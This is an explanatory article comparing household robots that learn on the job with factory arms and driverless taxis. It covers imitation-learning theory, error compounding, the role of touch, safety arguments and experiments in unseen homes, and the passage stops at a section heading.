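# Household robots that learn on the job: why they are harder to deploy than factory robots and self-driving cars

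## What is being compared: robots in factories, cars on roads, robots in homes

A household robot with arms handles objects in a private home, doing jobs such as taking plates out of a dishwasher, folding towels or picking toys off the floor. Several companies now build such robots, many of them humanoid, but they are still limited to pre-orders, trials and services in which people supervise the machine. By contrast, millions of industrial arms weld, lift and paint in factories, and driverless taxis carry paying passengers in several cities. One common explanation for this gap is that a home robot has to learn on the job, which means improving at a task with data it gathers while doing that task in the place of use, whether the update happens on the robot or at the maker's data centre. Judging that explanation requires knowing how each kind of machine gets its behaviour and what "harder to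 deploy" means.

### How each machine gets its behaviour

A person programs a typical factory arm for one station. The International Federation of Robotics page *Industrial robots* uses the definition in the standard ISO 8373:2021, an "automatically controlled, reprogrammable multipurpose manipulator". "Reprogrammable" means that a person, rather than the arm itself, can rewrite the arm's behaviour. The US workplace-safety regulator OSHA, in an older edition of its technical manual, describes the usual method as "teach-and-repeat", in which a trained operator uses a hand-held control, the teach pendant, to move the arm slowly through a task that the arm then repeats. The research group Epoch AI gives the example of a FANUC arm that welds the same joint on a car frame thousands of times. The line brings every frame to the same spot, so the arm doesn't need to be able to handle a misplaced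 frame.

A driverless taxi's software is trained centrally and tested before release. Waymo's own account, *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), describes two training loops. In the inner loop, the driving model practises in a simulator, which rewards or penalises its actions. In the outer loop, an automated critic searches records of real drives for poor driving, and Waymo generates a better alternative for each case to use as training data. Waymo then tests the new version in simulation and releases it only once its safety framework "confirms the absence of unreasonable risk". Between releases, a car on the street runs the last approved version. A separate onboard layer checks every path the model proposes against physical limits and traffic law, according to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026).

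The maker of a home robot also trains its model centrally, then often adapts it with data from homes. Figure, an American humanoid company, has done both. In *Project Go-Big*, it announced a partnership with Brookfield, which owns over 100,000 residential units, to help build a large training set for humanoids. Its Helix 02 model also used data from the places where the robot would work, according to a post on a Korean developers' forum, *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델* (2026). NEO, a rival humanoid from 1X, relies more on human operators. It sells for $20,000 but works under an operator in a virtual-reality headset, according to *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026) in the Russian technology magazine Компьютерра. NEO's hands have touch sensing and force control, but Vargas (2026), in *Home robots can already walk*, judged that such hardware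 still needs reliable autonomy before it can handle everyday chores.

### The vocabulary, with one dishwasher

In a video that accompanies Figure's *Introducing Helix 02*, a humanoid walks to a dishwasher, unloads it, stacks the dishes in cabinets across the room, then reloads the machine and starts it. The company counts 61 actions in four minutes, with no human help. The chore is difficult because the racks leave only centimetres for error, dishes come stacked or slippery, and every load is different, according to Figure's *Helix Loads the Dishwasher*. The video is a demonstration and gives little evidence of reliability. Figure gave no error rate or count of attempts, and the dishes were plastic, according to The Decoder's *Figure AI shows robot that really puts its hip into dishwasher duty*.

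A robot's policy is the learned program that turns what it senses into what it does next. In *Vision-Language-Action Models*, Kadam and Parsa (2026) write it as π(Aₜ | oₜ), the probability of a short block of upcoming movements, Aₜ, given the observation oₜ at time t. The observation combines camera images, an instruction in words and readings of the robot's own body. For a robot emptying the dishwasher, these would be a view of the rack, the words "put the bowls away" and the angle of each joint. The policy outputs the next block of arm and finger movements, the cameras provide a new view, and the cycle repeats.

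Many recent home robots use a vision-language-action model as their policy. This is a large neural network that takes in camera images and a spoken or written instruction and outputs robot movements. It usually starts from a model that already links pictures and text from the web. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotics* (2025) also requires the network to generate the control commands directly, so a network that only picks ready-made skills such as "grasp plate" from a menu does not qualify.

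Imitation learning trains a policy to copy recorded human demonstrations. A person repeatedly steers the robot's arms to unload the dishwasher, and the policy learns to make the same movements when its cameras show similar views. Steering a robot from a distance is called teleoperation. Scientific American's *Why Humanoid Robots Still Can't Survive in the Real World* describes teleoperation and simulation as the field's two main sources of training data. An operator may also steer the robot just to finish a chore that the policy cannot yet do, and an hour of this work can both empty the owner's dishwasher and give the maker an hour of recordings. When the policy is running the robot and a person takes over or corrects it, this is called an intervention.

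Reinforcement learning trains a policy on its own attempts, scored as better or worse. The simplest score is 1 if the plates end up whole in the cupboard and 0 if they do not. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), an experiment with 96 robots outside homes, writes the goal as maximising J(θ) = E[y(τ)]. Here θ stands for the policy's adjustable parameters, τ for one complete attempt and y(τ) for its score of 1 or 0, so J is just the expected success rate. (The algorithm in that experiment reaches for this goal in an unusual way: it retrains the policy to copy the parts of successful attempts that most resemble the run-up to failures.)

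Practice of this kind needs resets. Once the robot has emptied the dishwasher, someone has to put the plates back in the rack before it can try again. In simulation, a reset takes almost no effort, and Figure trained the layer of Helix 02 that handles balance and whole-body movement in more than 200,000 simulated environments at once. In the 96-robot experiment, human operators reset the scenes and marked each attempt as a success or failure. In ordinary use, the household refills the dishwasher anyway, but perhaps only once a day.

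Distribution shift is a difference between the situations a policy was trained on and those in which it is used. For example, a robot trained on white plates in one kitchen might be used in another with glass bowls, a rack that sticks and egg dried onto the forks. Kadam and Parsa review evidence that some vision-language-action models with near-perfect benchmark scores fail after small changes to the scene. Epoch AI found no tests of whether kitchen robots work as well with a nearly full dishwasher as with a nearly empty one. A zero-shot test checks for failures under distribution shift by putting the robot in a place, or giving it objects, for which nobody collected training data, though the robot may have been trained on the chore itself.

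A machine's operating domain is the set of places, conditions and tasks it is designed or approved for. Engineers of driverless cars call this the "operational design domain". In *Waymo's safety methodologies and safety readiness determinations*, Webb, Smith and colleagues tie each deployment decision to the risks of one particular domain. A driverless taxi's domain might be certain streets in certain weather. A cautious maker of home robots might restrict its robot to one model of dishwasher, with no sharp knives and no toddler in the kitchen. Each limit reduces the distribution shift but also makes the robot less useful to the family that bought it.

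### Four degrees of learning on the job

People use "learning on the job" for quite different arrangements. They differ in whose data change the policy and which robots receive the change.

1. With a fixed policy, the maker finishes training before the robot arrives. The robot unloads its thousandth dishwasher with the same policy as its first.
2. With fleet learning, robots in many kitchens send recordings to the maker, which retrains one shared policy and sends it to all of them. A glass that breaks in one home can change the grip of every robot.
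3. With adaptation to one home, recordings from a single kitchen change the policy for that kitchen only. The robot gets better with this family's bowls and this sticking rack.
4. With continuous updating on the robot, the policy changes as the work goes on, with no retraining at a data centre and no release of a new version. Tuesday's dropped cup alters Wednesday's grip.

The welding arm belongs at the first degree, or strictly speaking below it, because it replays a program and has no learned policy. Waymo's taxis are a clear case of fleet learning, because they improve together through new releases, not individually between them. Home robots are harder to place. According to the forum, Helix 02 was adapted to one place, and Kadam and Parsa describe further training on the target robot as the default for vision-language-action models. By contrast, for its next model, Helix 2.5, Figure rented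 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area in September 2026 and ran one frozen version of the model per chore, with no data from those homes and no tuning to them, according to *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”* from the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻. The model had learned the chores from training in other places.

At least one leading maker is trying to build robots that don't need to learn in the customer's home. The commercial reason is that, as Epoch AI puts it, a user would not want to retrain a robot after buying new pots and pans or a different duvet.

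None of these machines clearly reaches the fourth degree. Epoch AI describes a controller from Skild AI that adapts to jammed motors and missing limbs during operation, but it may do so without continuously updating its parameters. A network whose inputs include the last few seconds of experience can adjust its movements while its parameters stay frozen.

The degree of on-the-job learning also determines what can be checked in advance. Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025) describes twelve acceptance criteria that the company applies before it releases a safety-relevant software update, enters a new area or introduces a new vehicle. Fleet learning suits this kind of review because each release is one policy that engineers can examine before any robot runs it. If every home has its own adapted policy, there may be thousands to examine. If those policies also update continuously, each will differ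 slightly from the version that passed review by the end of the same day.

### What "harder to deploy" can mean

A robot can be harder to deploy because it needs more human help, measured as the time people spend steering, correcting, resetting and labelling for each hour it runs. A robot that one operator steers throughout needs at least an hour of help per hour. Epoch AI reports that Amazon's Vulcan, a warehouse arm that picks and stows goods, needs a person only in the rare cases it cannot handle.

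It can also mean that the maker needs more evidence to show the machine is safe. A welding arm behind a fence can hurt few people, and its movements are known in advance. Waymo has to show that its cars are safe in each new area. The evidence needed for a home robot depends on how much harm it can do, so a robot that carries a kettle past a child needs more than one that lifts plastic cups in an empty kitchen.

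It can also mean a higher cost per useful hour, which is the robot's lifetime cost, including upkeep and human help, divided by the hours of work the owner gets out of it. This figure depends on how those hours are counted. Epoch AI estimates that robots are typically three to ten times slower than people. A robot working at a fifth of human speed takes five hours to do chores that take a person one hour, so its cost per useful hour is five times higher if that work counts as one hour instead of five. Epoch AI thinks slowness matters little in homes, since the robot can work while the owner is out.

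These measures can move in opposite directions. An operator in a headset adds human help and cost, but the maker has to prove less about the policy while a person is steering. Homes could therefore be harder than roads by one measure but not by another.

### The setting and the method change together

People usually compare home robots with factory arms. In Ohio State News' *Why household robot servants are so hard to build*, the roboticist Ayonga Hereid observes that an assembly line is organised strictly enough for engineers to preprogram the robot's movements, whereas household objects lie about at random. *An Anatomy of Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) draws much the same contrast between structured factories and homes full of objects the robot has not seen before. These descriptions of the two settings seem right, but the factory arm also runs a program while the home robot runs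 a learned policy. If the home robot fails more often, the comparison cannot show how much of the difference comes from the home and how much from the learning.

A table with both distinctions keeps them apart. An arranged setting is one that people have shaped around the robot.

| | Arranged setting | Unarranged setting |
|---|---|---|
| Programmed behaviour | Welding arm: the same joint, in the same place, on every car frame | Early robot vacuum: hand-written rules for driving, bumping and turning |
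| Learned behaviour | Warehouse picker such as Amazon's Vulcan: thousands of kinds of item, in fixed storage pods | Home robot with arms such as Figure's humanoid: any dish, in any kitchen |

The robots in the bottom row use roughly the same method in different settings. Vulcan handles rigid books and fragile bags of sweets at close to human speed, and roboticists interviewed by Epoch AI put reliability in such warehouses above 99%. This is fairly good evidence that a learned policy does not in itself keep a robot out of commercial service. But Vulcan works in a zone without people and hardly moves from its spot.

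The right-hand column is weaker evidence. Robot vacuums, which have sold widely for years, show that some robots can work in homes that weren't designed for them, though Ohio State News also notes that owners have to arrange the floor first by clearing away cables and small furniture. Vacuums also don't pick up objects, so the comparison changes the task as well as the method. A fairer comparison would use the same chore. Epoch AI describes robots from DYNA Robotics that fold towels for commercial clients, and robots from Physical Intelligence that fold laundry in homes they have not been in before. Even these tasks differ, because the commercial clients send uniform towels and napkins while a family's laundry includes jeans.

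Driverless taxis fall somewhere between factory robots and home robots. Streets weren't built for Waymo's cars, but lanes, signs and traffic law give roads some order, and Waymo maps each new area in detail before carrying passengers there. Scientific American argues that humanoids have a harder job than cars because homes are far more variable than highways. That may well be true, but the tasks also differ. A car has to avoid contact with objects, while a home robot has to handle them to do chores such as unloading a dishwasher.

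Choosing different examples would not separate the effects of learning from those of the home, since makers turn to learning largely because nobody can write a program for every kitchen. The table also groups robots that stopped learning before they left the factory with robots that keep learning in customers' homes. Isolating the effect of learning on the job would require running the same robot on the same chore in the same homes, once with a fixed policy and once with a policy that updates from what happens there.

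## Theoretical arguments for and against the home being harder

Without such a controlled comparison, roboticists have argued from what is involved when a robot copies people, touches objects and practises tasks. Five of their arguments suggest that the home is harder than the factory or the road, while a sixth suggests that it is an easier place to start than the road. Much of the disagreement is about how often someone can correct a robot's mistakes, and the mathematics of imitation learning shows why that matters so much.

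### Errors compound

The oldest of the arguments has four premises:

1. A policy that copies demonstrations makes a small error now and then.
2. An error puts the robot in a situation that the demonstrations did not include, such as a cup lying on its side in the rack.
3. In unfamiliar situations the policy makes more errors.
4. Chores take many steps.

It follows that a policy can copy each step well and still do badly over a whole chore.

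*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) proves a bound on how mistakes can compound when a robot learns by copying an expert. Suppose a chore has T steps, each step receives a penalty from 0 (fine) to 1 (bad), and the robot's policy departs from the expert's choice with probability ε in the situations that arise when the expert does the chore. The robot's total penalty can then exceed the expert's by up to T²ε. The bound grows with the square of T because a mistake can happen at any of the T steps and can spoil all the remaining steps, on average half the chore. If the policy slips on 1% of steps and each slip spoils everything after it, a 50-step chore has about 11 bad steps on average and a 100-step chore about 37. If each slip affected only its own step, the averages would be 0.5 and 1.

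*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. The expert demonstrates the task and the policy learns to copy. Then the policy runs on its own, and the expert supplies the right action for each situation it reaches. These corrections are added to the original data, the policy trains again on all of it, and the cycle repeats. The data therefore come to include cups lying on their sides. After enough rounds, the extra cost is at most roughly uTε, where ε is the error rate in situations that the policy itself produces, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards.

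Whether the remedy works depends on u. If the expert can get back on course within a few steps, u is a small constant and the bound grows in proportion to the length of the chore, T. If one wrong action can ruin everything that follows, u can be as large as T, and the bound is back at T²ε. An expert can stand a toppled cup up again in a step or two but cannot restore a smashed glass. Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game and on Super Mario Bros., where nothing breaks permanently.

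A simpler calculation treats a chore as a chain of steps that must all succeed. A 50-step chore succeeds about 61% of the time at 99% per step (0.99⁵⁰), and about 95% of the time at 99.9%. Figure counted 61 actions in its dishwasher video, so at 99% per action only about 54% of such runs would have no slips. Retries change these numbers a great deal. The table's numbers hold only if the robot notices every failure, nothing has broken, and each new try is as likely to work as the first.

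| Success per try | 50-step chore, no retries | One retry per step | Two retries per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.5% | 61% | 95% |
| 99% | 61% | 99.5% | over 99.99% |
| 99.9% | 95% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |

A robot that fails one try in ten at each step of a long task will almost never finish the task without retries. If it can retry each step twice, it does as well as a robot that fails one try in a thousand and never retries.

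Those assumptions are generous, though. A rack that sticks once will probably stick again. If half of all retries fail for the same reason as the first try, the 99% robot with one retry finishes 78% of its chores, down from 99.5%. If one slip in ten breaks something, it finishes about 95% no matter how often it retries. A retry also has to start with the cup on its side, and a policy that has only seen clean demonstrations performs worst in such situations, so much of the harm from compounding error comes from making retries fail.

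Later theory makes it less clear that a robot has to learn from its own mistakes on the job. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) showed that when a policy is trained to copy an expert, its shortfall against the expert need not grow with the square of the number of steps, T. The paper analysed training with the logarithmic loss, which penalises a policy more heavily the less probability it gave to what the expert actually did. If the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, and a single policy covers all steps, the shortfall grows only in proportion to T, and correcting the policy as it runs cannot improve on this without further assumptions. The main result assumes that the expert's behaviour is among the policies that training could find. In tests on a simulated walker and an Atari game, longer tasks did not make the copy worse.

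Robot arms may fall outside this result. A wrist angle is continuous, so a copy of it is always slightly off, whereas a chess program can match an expert's move exactly. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that with continuous actions, the error of a simple, smooth policy can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even in a system where disturbances die out by themselves. It also shows that for some problems in unstable systems, the error grows exponentially for every method that learns from demonstrations alone.

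Two common practices seem to limit much of this error growth. One is action chunking, in which the robot carries out a short block of movements before it uses new camera images. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) proved in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* that long enough blocks prevent exponential growth if the machine is stable without feedback from the policy. They argue that this condition naturally describes arms in which a fast low-level controller tracks a commanded hand position. The second practice, which they recommend for less stable machines, is to add random noise to the expert's movements during some demonstrations, so that the recordings include small recoveries. Neither practice requires repeated rounds of expert correction.

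Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, then examined why chunking works, using 90 simulated tasks with 50 human demonstrations each, further simulated tests and real robots. Chunking helped partly because it reduced compounding errors and partly because people act with a delay. In the 90 tasks, what the demonstrator had seen ten time steps earlier predicted an action better than what was in view at that moment. The rest of the benefit resembled that of combining several policies into one. Compounding is therefore a real problem in practice, but makers can partly remedy it before a robot reaches a customer.

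The theorems also apply to any task, and chores are not especially long. A car that makes ten driving decisions a second makes 12,000 in a 20-minute ride. If errors compound worse in homes, it must be because homes raise the error rate ε, make mistakes harder to undo, or make corrections harder to get. The other arguments are about those three things.

### Homes vary, and families won't rebuild them

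The argument from variety is that homes differ from one another, and from one hour to the next, more than factories or roads do. This distribution shift raises ε, the error rate per step. The rate will also stay higher in homes, because a family won't rebuild its kitchen to suit a robot the way a factory owner will rebuild a production line. The effect could be large. If a policy makes an error on 1% of steps in the kitchens it trained in and on 5% in a new one, its success rate on a 50-step chore with no retries drops from 61% to 8%.

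Agility Robotics, which sells humanoids to warehouses and factories, argues in *The Realistic Pathway to Home* that homes are harder because conditions can change from minute to minute and people want many more tasks done there. A car has to stay on the road and can only go forwards, backwards, left or right, whereas people expect a humanoid to go wherever they go. Corso (2026), a computer-vision professor at the University of Michigan, adds in a Fortune commentary, *Beyond the CES hype*, that homes differ in their residents' habits as well as their floor plans.

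The weakest part of the argument that homes are harder is the claim that families won't adapt. The roboticist Bram Vanderborght says his robot vacuum skips any room whose door he has forgotten to open, so he evidently does open the doors for it on other days. People also scrape plates and stack them at the angle a dishwasher requires. They will probably do something similar for a robot if it saves them enough work to justify the extra tidying.

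Counting differences between homes also overstates the problem, because many of them don't affect what the robot should do. Wallpaper doesn't change how it should lift a bowl, though a rack that sticks does. A single home also varies much less than all homes together. A family uses the same plates every week, which is a better reason to adapt a policy to that home than to keep robots out of homes. The family can also limit where the robot goes, for example by keeping it out of the nursery, whereas anyone can step or drive into a street. Agility's comparison and Scientific American's contrast between homes and highways may be right for handling objects, but driverless taxis work on city streets, which are much messier than highways.

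### Chores consist of contact

Unlike a car, a household robot has to touch objects, and the result depends on grip, weight, friction and softness, most of which a camera can't measure. Small position errors also matter more, since a car can drift ten centimetres within its lane safely, but a gripper that is two centimetres off misses the handle of a cup. If robots lack the sensors and data to handle contact and positioning, they will make frequent errors on chores, even in a familiar kitchen.

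Rodney Brooks, whose companies built the Roomba and who now makes wheeled warehouse robots, gives the most detailed version of the argument about touch in *Why Today’s Humanoids Won’t Learn Dexterity*. He argues that machine learning succeeded with speech, images and text because engineers had already worked out how to capture each signal and reduce it to the parts that matter to people. Telephone engineers, for example, had learned which parts of a voice a listener needs. Nobody has done this for touch, he says, so there is no established way to record it, store it or play it back. Yet people depend on touch, and a human hand has about 17,000 low-threshold touch receptors, roughly 1,000 of them at the tip of each finger. Brooks describes two videos from Roland Johansson's laboratory in Sweden. In the first, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the second, her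 fingertips are anaesthetised, and she fumbles repeatedly and takes about four times as long.

Brooks also quotes his colleague Benjie Holson, who guessed from videos that robots trained on demonstrations work to a precision of about 1–3 cm. Holson notes that this is good enough for folding towels, because a robot can fold a towel by pinching and pulling and can see whether its grip is right. It would be too imprecise for handling a match. Brooks doubts that robots should learn a direct mapping from sensing to movement, since people seem to follow a plan and use touch to adjust it.

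The match experiment shows that losing fingertip touch makes a person slow and clumsy, but not that a robot can't do without touch. The woman did light the match, and she still had feeling in the rest of her hand. Slowness also may not matter much in an empty house. A reader of Brooks's essay raised the case of a woman born without a sense of touch who lives independently and holds a job. Brooks replied that her dexterity is very different from other people's, and that no one without touch can reach into a bag and pull out the right object without looking. His reply seems fair against companies that promise a full replacement for human hands, but weaker against a robot that only does laundry and dishes. NEO's hands already sense touch, but sensors alone don't supply the recordings a policy would need to learn from.

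Contact also makes simulation less useful. Scientific American lists friction and soft materials among the reasons a task that is easy in a simulator can fail in reality. This is probably a bigger problem for household robots than for cars, because a driving simulator mostly has to reproduce how other vehicles move, while a household one has to reproduce how a towel crumples in a robot's hand. The difficulty of contact also helps explain why a robot that dances well may be no use in a kitchen. The newsletter Understanding AI argues that dance routines tell us little about useful work, because most physical labour is handling objects, and even picking up a Coke can is very difficult.

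The need to make physical contact with objects is a good explanation for why household robots lag behind self-driving cars. It does little to explain why they lag behind factory robots, which also grip, push and insert things all day. That second gap has to come from the greater variety in homes or from the people nearby.

### Chores have no agreed score and no free reset

According to this argument, chores lack the scores and resets that reinforcement learning needs, so a household robot depends on human demonstrations. Foster and colleagues mention the difficulty of scoring as a standard motive for imitation learning, since it is often simple to show a robot what to do but hard to write down a reward that would produce the same behaviour. Vanderborght invites readers to try describing in a few lines how a robot should tidy a child's bedroom. Such a description would have to cover details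 like whether a half-built Lego castle goes back in its box.

Success is harder to judge in tidying a bedroom than in many other chores, however. Putting away the plates has succeeded if they are whole and in the cupboard. One of Holson's challenge tasks for humanoids is to hang up a man's shirt that starts with one sleeve inside out and must end with at least one button fastened, and anyone could judge the result from a photograph. Chores seem to range from ones with an obvious end state to ones that depend on a particular family's taste. For the second kind, a complaint from the owner still counts as a score, though a rather uninformative one.

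Families reset most chores in the course of daily life, but slowly. One dishwasher load a day gives 365 attempts a year, so a fault that occurs once in a thousand loads would appear in a given home about every three years. Across 10,000 homes, it would appear about ten times a day. For rare faults, slow resets are therefore a strong argument against a robot that learns only from its own home, but a weak one against robots that pool their data across homes.

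### Trying things out can do damage

To learn by trial and error, a robot has to take actions whose results it can't predict. Some of these actions will break objects or hurt people, and a home contains children, pets and visitors, with no fence between them and the robot. By this argument, a household robot can't learn in the home where it works.

Agility accepts that its robots still fall, and says this is tolerable inside a closed work cell but not in a home. It also lists the risks of fingers getting caught in joints, misjudging heavy or hot objects, and failing to recognise people. Brooks says falls are dangerous because today's humanoids balance by using powerful motors to pump energy into stiff legs. When a robot loses its balance, that energy swings its metal limbs through the air. The danger rises sharply with size, because a robot twice as large in every direction has eight times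 the mass and, Brooks reckons, needs eight times the energy. (It also has twice as far to fall, so the energy of the fall is sixteen times greater.) He advises people to stay at least three metres from a full-size walking robot, and most kitchens are too small for that.

This is a serious objection to legs. It applies much less to an arm on a heavy wheeled base, and Brooks himself expects the machines called humanoids to end up with wheels. The premise about learning is also too strong, because a robot can carry out the best policy it has, with no deliberate experiments, and its maker can still learn from the recordings. With DAgger, a person provides the corrections. Riskier practice can take place in a mock kitchen with nobody in it. A strong machine near people is still dangerous while its policy is unreliable, whether or not the robot is learning.

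### Levine's case for an early start

Sergey Levine, a robotics professor at UC Berkeley and co-founder of Physical Intelligence, put the opposing case to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Fully autonomous robots are much closer than you think*. Most parents would let a child try to wash the dishes without someone constantly at their side, even though dishes can break. Nobody would leave a teenager to learn driving alone. Spelled out, the argument runs:

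1. In many chores a mistake does little harm and is easy to see, and the robot can correct it.
2. A corrected mistake finishes the job and also teaches the robot how to avoid the mistake next time.
3. People who work with the robot want it to succeed, so they will help it, and their help is training data.
4. A robot can be useful with one narrow duty, and its owners can add others as it improves.
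5. On the road, mistakes have such serious consequences that a car can't make them, correct them and learn.

Levine argues that robots that handle objects can begin to learn from real work at a lower level of ability than cars could. He calls manipulation in some ways a "much, much harder problem" than driving, but claims it is easier to get started. He makes the separate point that any robot project now begins with far better machine perception than Google's car project had in 2009.

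Ross and colleagues' theorem gives the first three premises a precise form. If people and robots can undo mistakes within a few steps, u is small, and if help is plentiful, the robot gets the corrections DAgger needs during its ordinary work. The retry table supports the same conclusion. Levine also describes a laundry-folding robot that picked up two T-shirts by accident and threw the extra one back in the bin, and another robot that set a fallen shopping bag upright, though nobody had set out to collect data on either behavior. While developing a model called π0.5, his team found that once it was fairly competent, they could improve it by telling it in words what to do next, such as putting the cup in the sink, without steering its arms. These are a company founder's anecdotes, but they are directly relevant to whether robots can recover from their own mistakes and whether ordinary people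 could correct them.

Corso disagrees about how serious a mistake would be. He writes that home robots must work safely and efficiently 99.999% of the time, because a single error could mean a burner left on, a missed pill or a fall in the shower. He doesn't say what the percentage measures. As a share of time, it allows about five minutes of malfunction a year. As a share of chores, at three a day, it allows one failure in about 90 years, and each step of a 50-step chore with no retries would need to succeed 99.99998% of the time. Agility's remark that 95% reliability is unacceptable is similarly unclear, since it comes in a discussion of injuries and most failed chores injure nobody. Leaving one load of laundry in twenty unfolded would be annoying, but a robot that injured someone one day in twenty would quickly be taken off the market.

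Corso's examples show the limits of Levine's first premise. A missed pill can't be taken back once the harm is done, and a burner left on in an empty house gives no sign until it is too late. Levine grants that some manipulation is truly safety-critical. For those cases he relies on common sense from large pretrained models, which can let a robot guess what a slippery-floor sign implies without having to fall first. Whether such guesses are good enough is an open question. A robot can learn if its mistakes are mostly recoverable, but that may be nowhere near enough for safety. As an illustration, suppose a robot does ten 50-step chores a day and slips on 1% of steps, which is five slips a day. Even if 999 in every 1,000 slips are harmless, the household still has a harmful one about every 200 days.

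A different problem with the third premise is that a robot is worth more if it works while its owner is out, but the owner can't correct it then. A remote operator could take over, but that would cost money, and Corso objects that today's robots already let outsiders see inside private homes. The robot may therefore save its owner very little time in the early months, when it needs the most correction.

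Driving automation was also useful long before it was near-perfect. Corso recalls that cars went from basic cruise control to adaptive cruise control and lane following, one problem at a time, and he recommends the same approach for home robots. He and Levine largely agree on gradual growth. However, a driver sat behind the wheel throughout that history, and cars had to be near-perfect only when the driver was removed. A household robot might avoid such a large step, since its owner can let it fold towels alone long before letting it carry hot soup. But a full-size humanoid can still fall on a toddler, even if it only folds towels, so Levine's argument suits light or slow robots best. His argument also applies to handling objects anywhere, so a company could accept all of it and start with commercial laundries instead of homes. One of his own examples is a robot that starts by making coffee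 and ends up running the coffee shop.

### Which premises measurement could settle

The theorems hold wherever their assumptions do. Whether kitchens meet those assumptions is an empirical matter, and so are most of the other premises.

| Premise | What would test it |
|---|---|
| One slip makes further slips more likely | Run one policy on short and long chores built from the same actions, and compare its error rate before and after the first slip |
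| Variety in homes raises the error rate, and tidying won't fix it | Run a fixed policy in familiar homes, in new homes, and in new homes after the family has spent ten minutes tidying |
| The lack of touch data holds robots back | Train two policies on the same demonstrations, one with touch signals and one without, and compare them on towels, glasses and matches |
| Chores have no agreed score | Ask the family and several strangers to mark the same recordings, and measure how often they agree |
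| Most household mistakes are recoverable | Log every slip in ordinary homes, with who noticed it, how long the repair took and what it cost |
| Owners will supply the corrections | Track minutes of help per hour of robot work over several months, including how many owners give up |

The log of slips would be the most useful evidence, because both the DAgger bound and Levine's case depend on what it records. It would have to be long, since the slips that matter most are the rarest. Even then, no measurement can settle which risks should be acceptable. A family might tolerate a broken glass every month but not one scalded child in ten thousand homes.

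## Experiments in homes the robot has never seen

If differences between homes hold household robots back, a robot should do much worse in a new home than in the place where it trained. Roboticists have tested this since 2018, at first with single grasps and now with whole chores. In September 2026, Figure's humanoid attempted three chores in 30 rented homes and completed them in 56% of 420 trials. It is hard to tell how many of the other trials failed because the home was new.

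### From single grasps to whole chores

In 2018 Abhinav Gupta and colleagues published *Robot Learning in Homes*. They built a mobile arm for under $3,000, recorded 28,000 grasps in several houses, and had the robot pick up new objects in homes where it had never been. The policy trained on home data did 43.7% better than one trained on laboratory data. This was good evidence that a robot benefits from seeing real carpets and lighting, but each trial tested only one grasp.

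In *On Bringing Robots Home* (2023), Nur Muhammad Mahi Shafiullah and colleagues tested Dobb-E, a system for teaching robots short tasks such as opening doors and drawers. People recorded 13 hours of demonstrations in 22 New York homes with a cheap grabber stick that held an iPhone. In each new home, someone then demonstrated the task for about five minutes, and the model trained on those recordings for another fifteen. The robot succeeded 81% of the time across 109 tasks in 10 homes. This result suggests that a robot needs very little data from a new home to learn a short task, but it doesn't measure how well a robot would work there without that training.

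A year later, *Robot Utility Models*, by Haritheja Etukuru and colleagues, dropped the local training. It used one fixed policy for each of five tasks: opening cabinet doors, opening drawers, picking up napkins, picking up paper bags and standing fallen objects upright. The robot succeeded about 90% of the time in new places with new objects. That figure includes retries, which a separate AI model triggered when it detected a failure.

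Since then, researchers have collected far more data and moved on to longer tasks. *RDT2*, a model presented at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026, learned from over 10,000 hours of demonstrations recorded with a handheld device, about 770 times as many as Dobb-E had.

### Training in a hundred homes

In April 2025 Physical Intelligence released π0.5, a vision-language-action model for wheeled robots that clean kitchens and bedrooms in unfamiliar homes. A job can last 10 to 15 minutes. The model first outputs a short instruction in words, such as "pick up the sponge", and then generates the movements to carry it out.

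The company had about 400 hours of recordings from mobile robots in 104 homes. Its researchers trained versions of the model on data from different numbers of locations, from 3 to 104, and tested them in rooms that were new to all of them. The robot completed more of each task as the number of training locations grew. Another version, trained on data from the test rooms themselves, did about as well as the one trained on 104 other locations, which suggests that being in an unfamiliar room no longer hurt the robot's performance much on these tasks.

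That result has two limits. The researchers made most of these comparisons in mock kitchens and bedrooms, and used three real homes for a final check. They also gave partial credit, so putting half the dishes in the sink earned about half the score. A robot that always leaves one dish in ten on the counter would score 90% this way, but 0% if only a completely cleared counter counted. Partial credit helps detect whether more training homes improve performance, but is less useful to a buyer who wants to know how often the kitchen will be clean.

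The mobile robots' own recordings were not enough by themselves. Physical Intelligence explains that a vision-language-action model can train on any mix of movements, images and text, including movements from simpler robots with one arm or no wheels. Its researchers removed one kind of data at a time and measured how often the robot went for the object named in an instruction:

| Training data | Familiar kinds of object | Unfamiliar kinds of object |
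|---|---|---|
| Everything | 86% | 94% |
| Without images and text from the web | 86% | 80% |
| Without the older data from other kinds of robot | 74% | 67% |
| Without data from stationary robots in many other homes | 66% | 33% |

Web data made no difference with familiar objects but helped with unfamiliar ones. The biggest loss came from removing the stationary robots, even though those machines couldn't drive around a room as the tested robot did. Seeing many homes seems to matter a great deal, and a cheaper robot can do some of the seeing. (The full model's higher score on unfamiliar objects is odd, and probably reflects which objects the researchers happened to pick.)

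In its next major test of transfer, π0.7 (2026), Physical Intelligence varied the robot as well as the home. The company trained the model with prompts that included detailed instructions, generated pictures of intermediate goals and information about each recording. The model can carry out multi-stage tasks with kitchen appliances in unfamiliar places, and one robot used it to fold laundry without any training examples of that robot doing the task. If this result holds up, a maker could redesign its robot's arms without recording every chore again.

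These systems are hard to rank against their competitors. According to *Section 6 · what the recipe buys*, a set of study notes on π0.5, the π0.5 paper has no head-to-head comparison with Google's Gemini Robotics or other closed models. Figure compared Helix 2.5 only with its own models.

### What Figure tested

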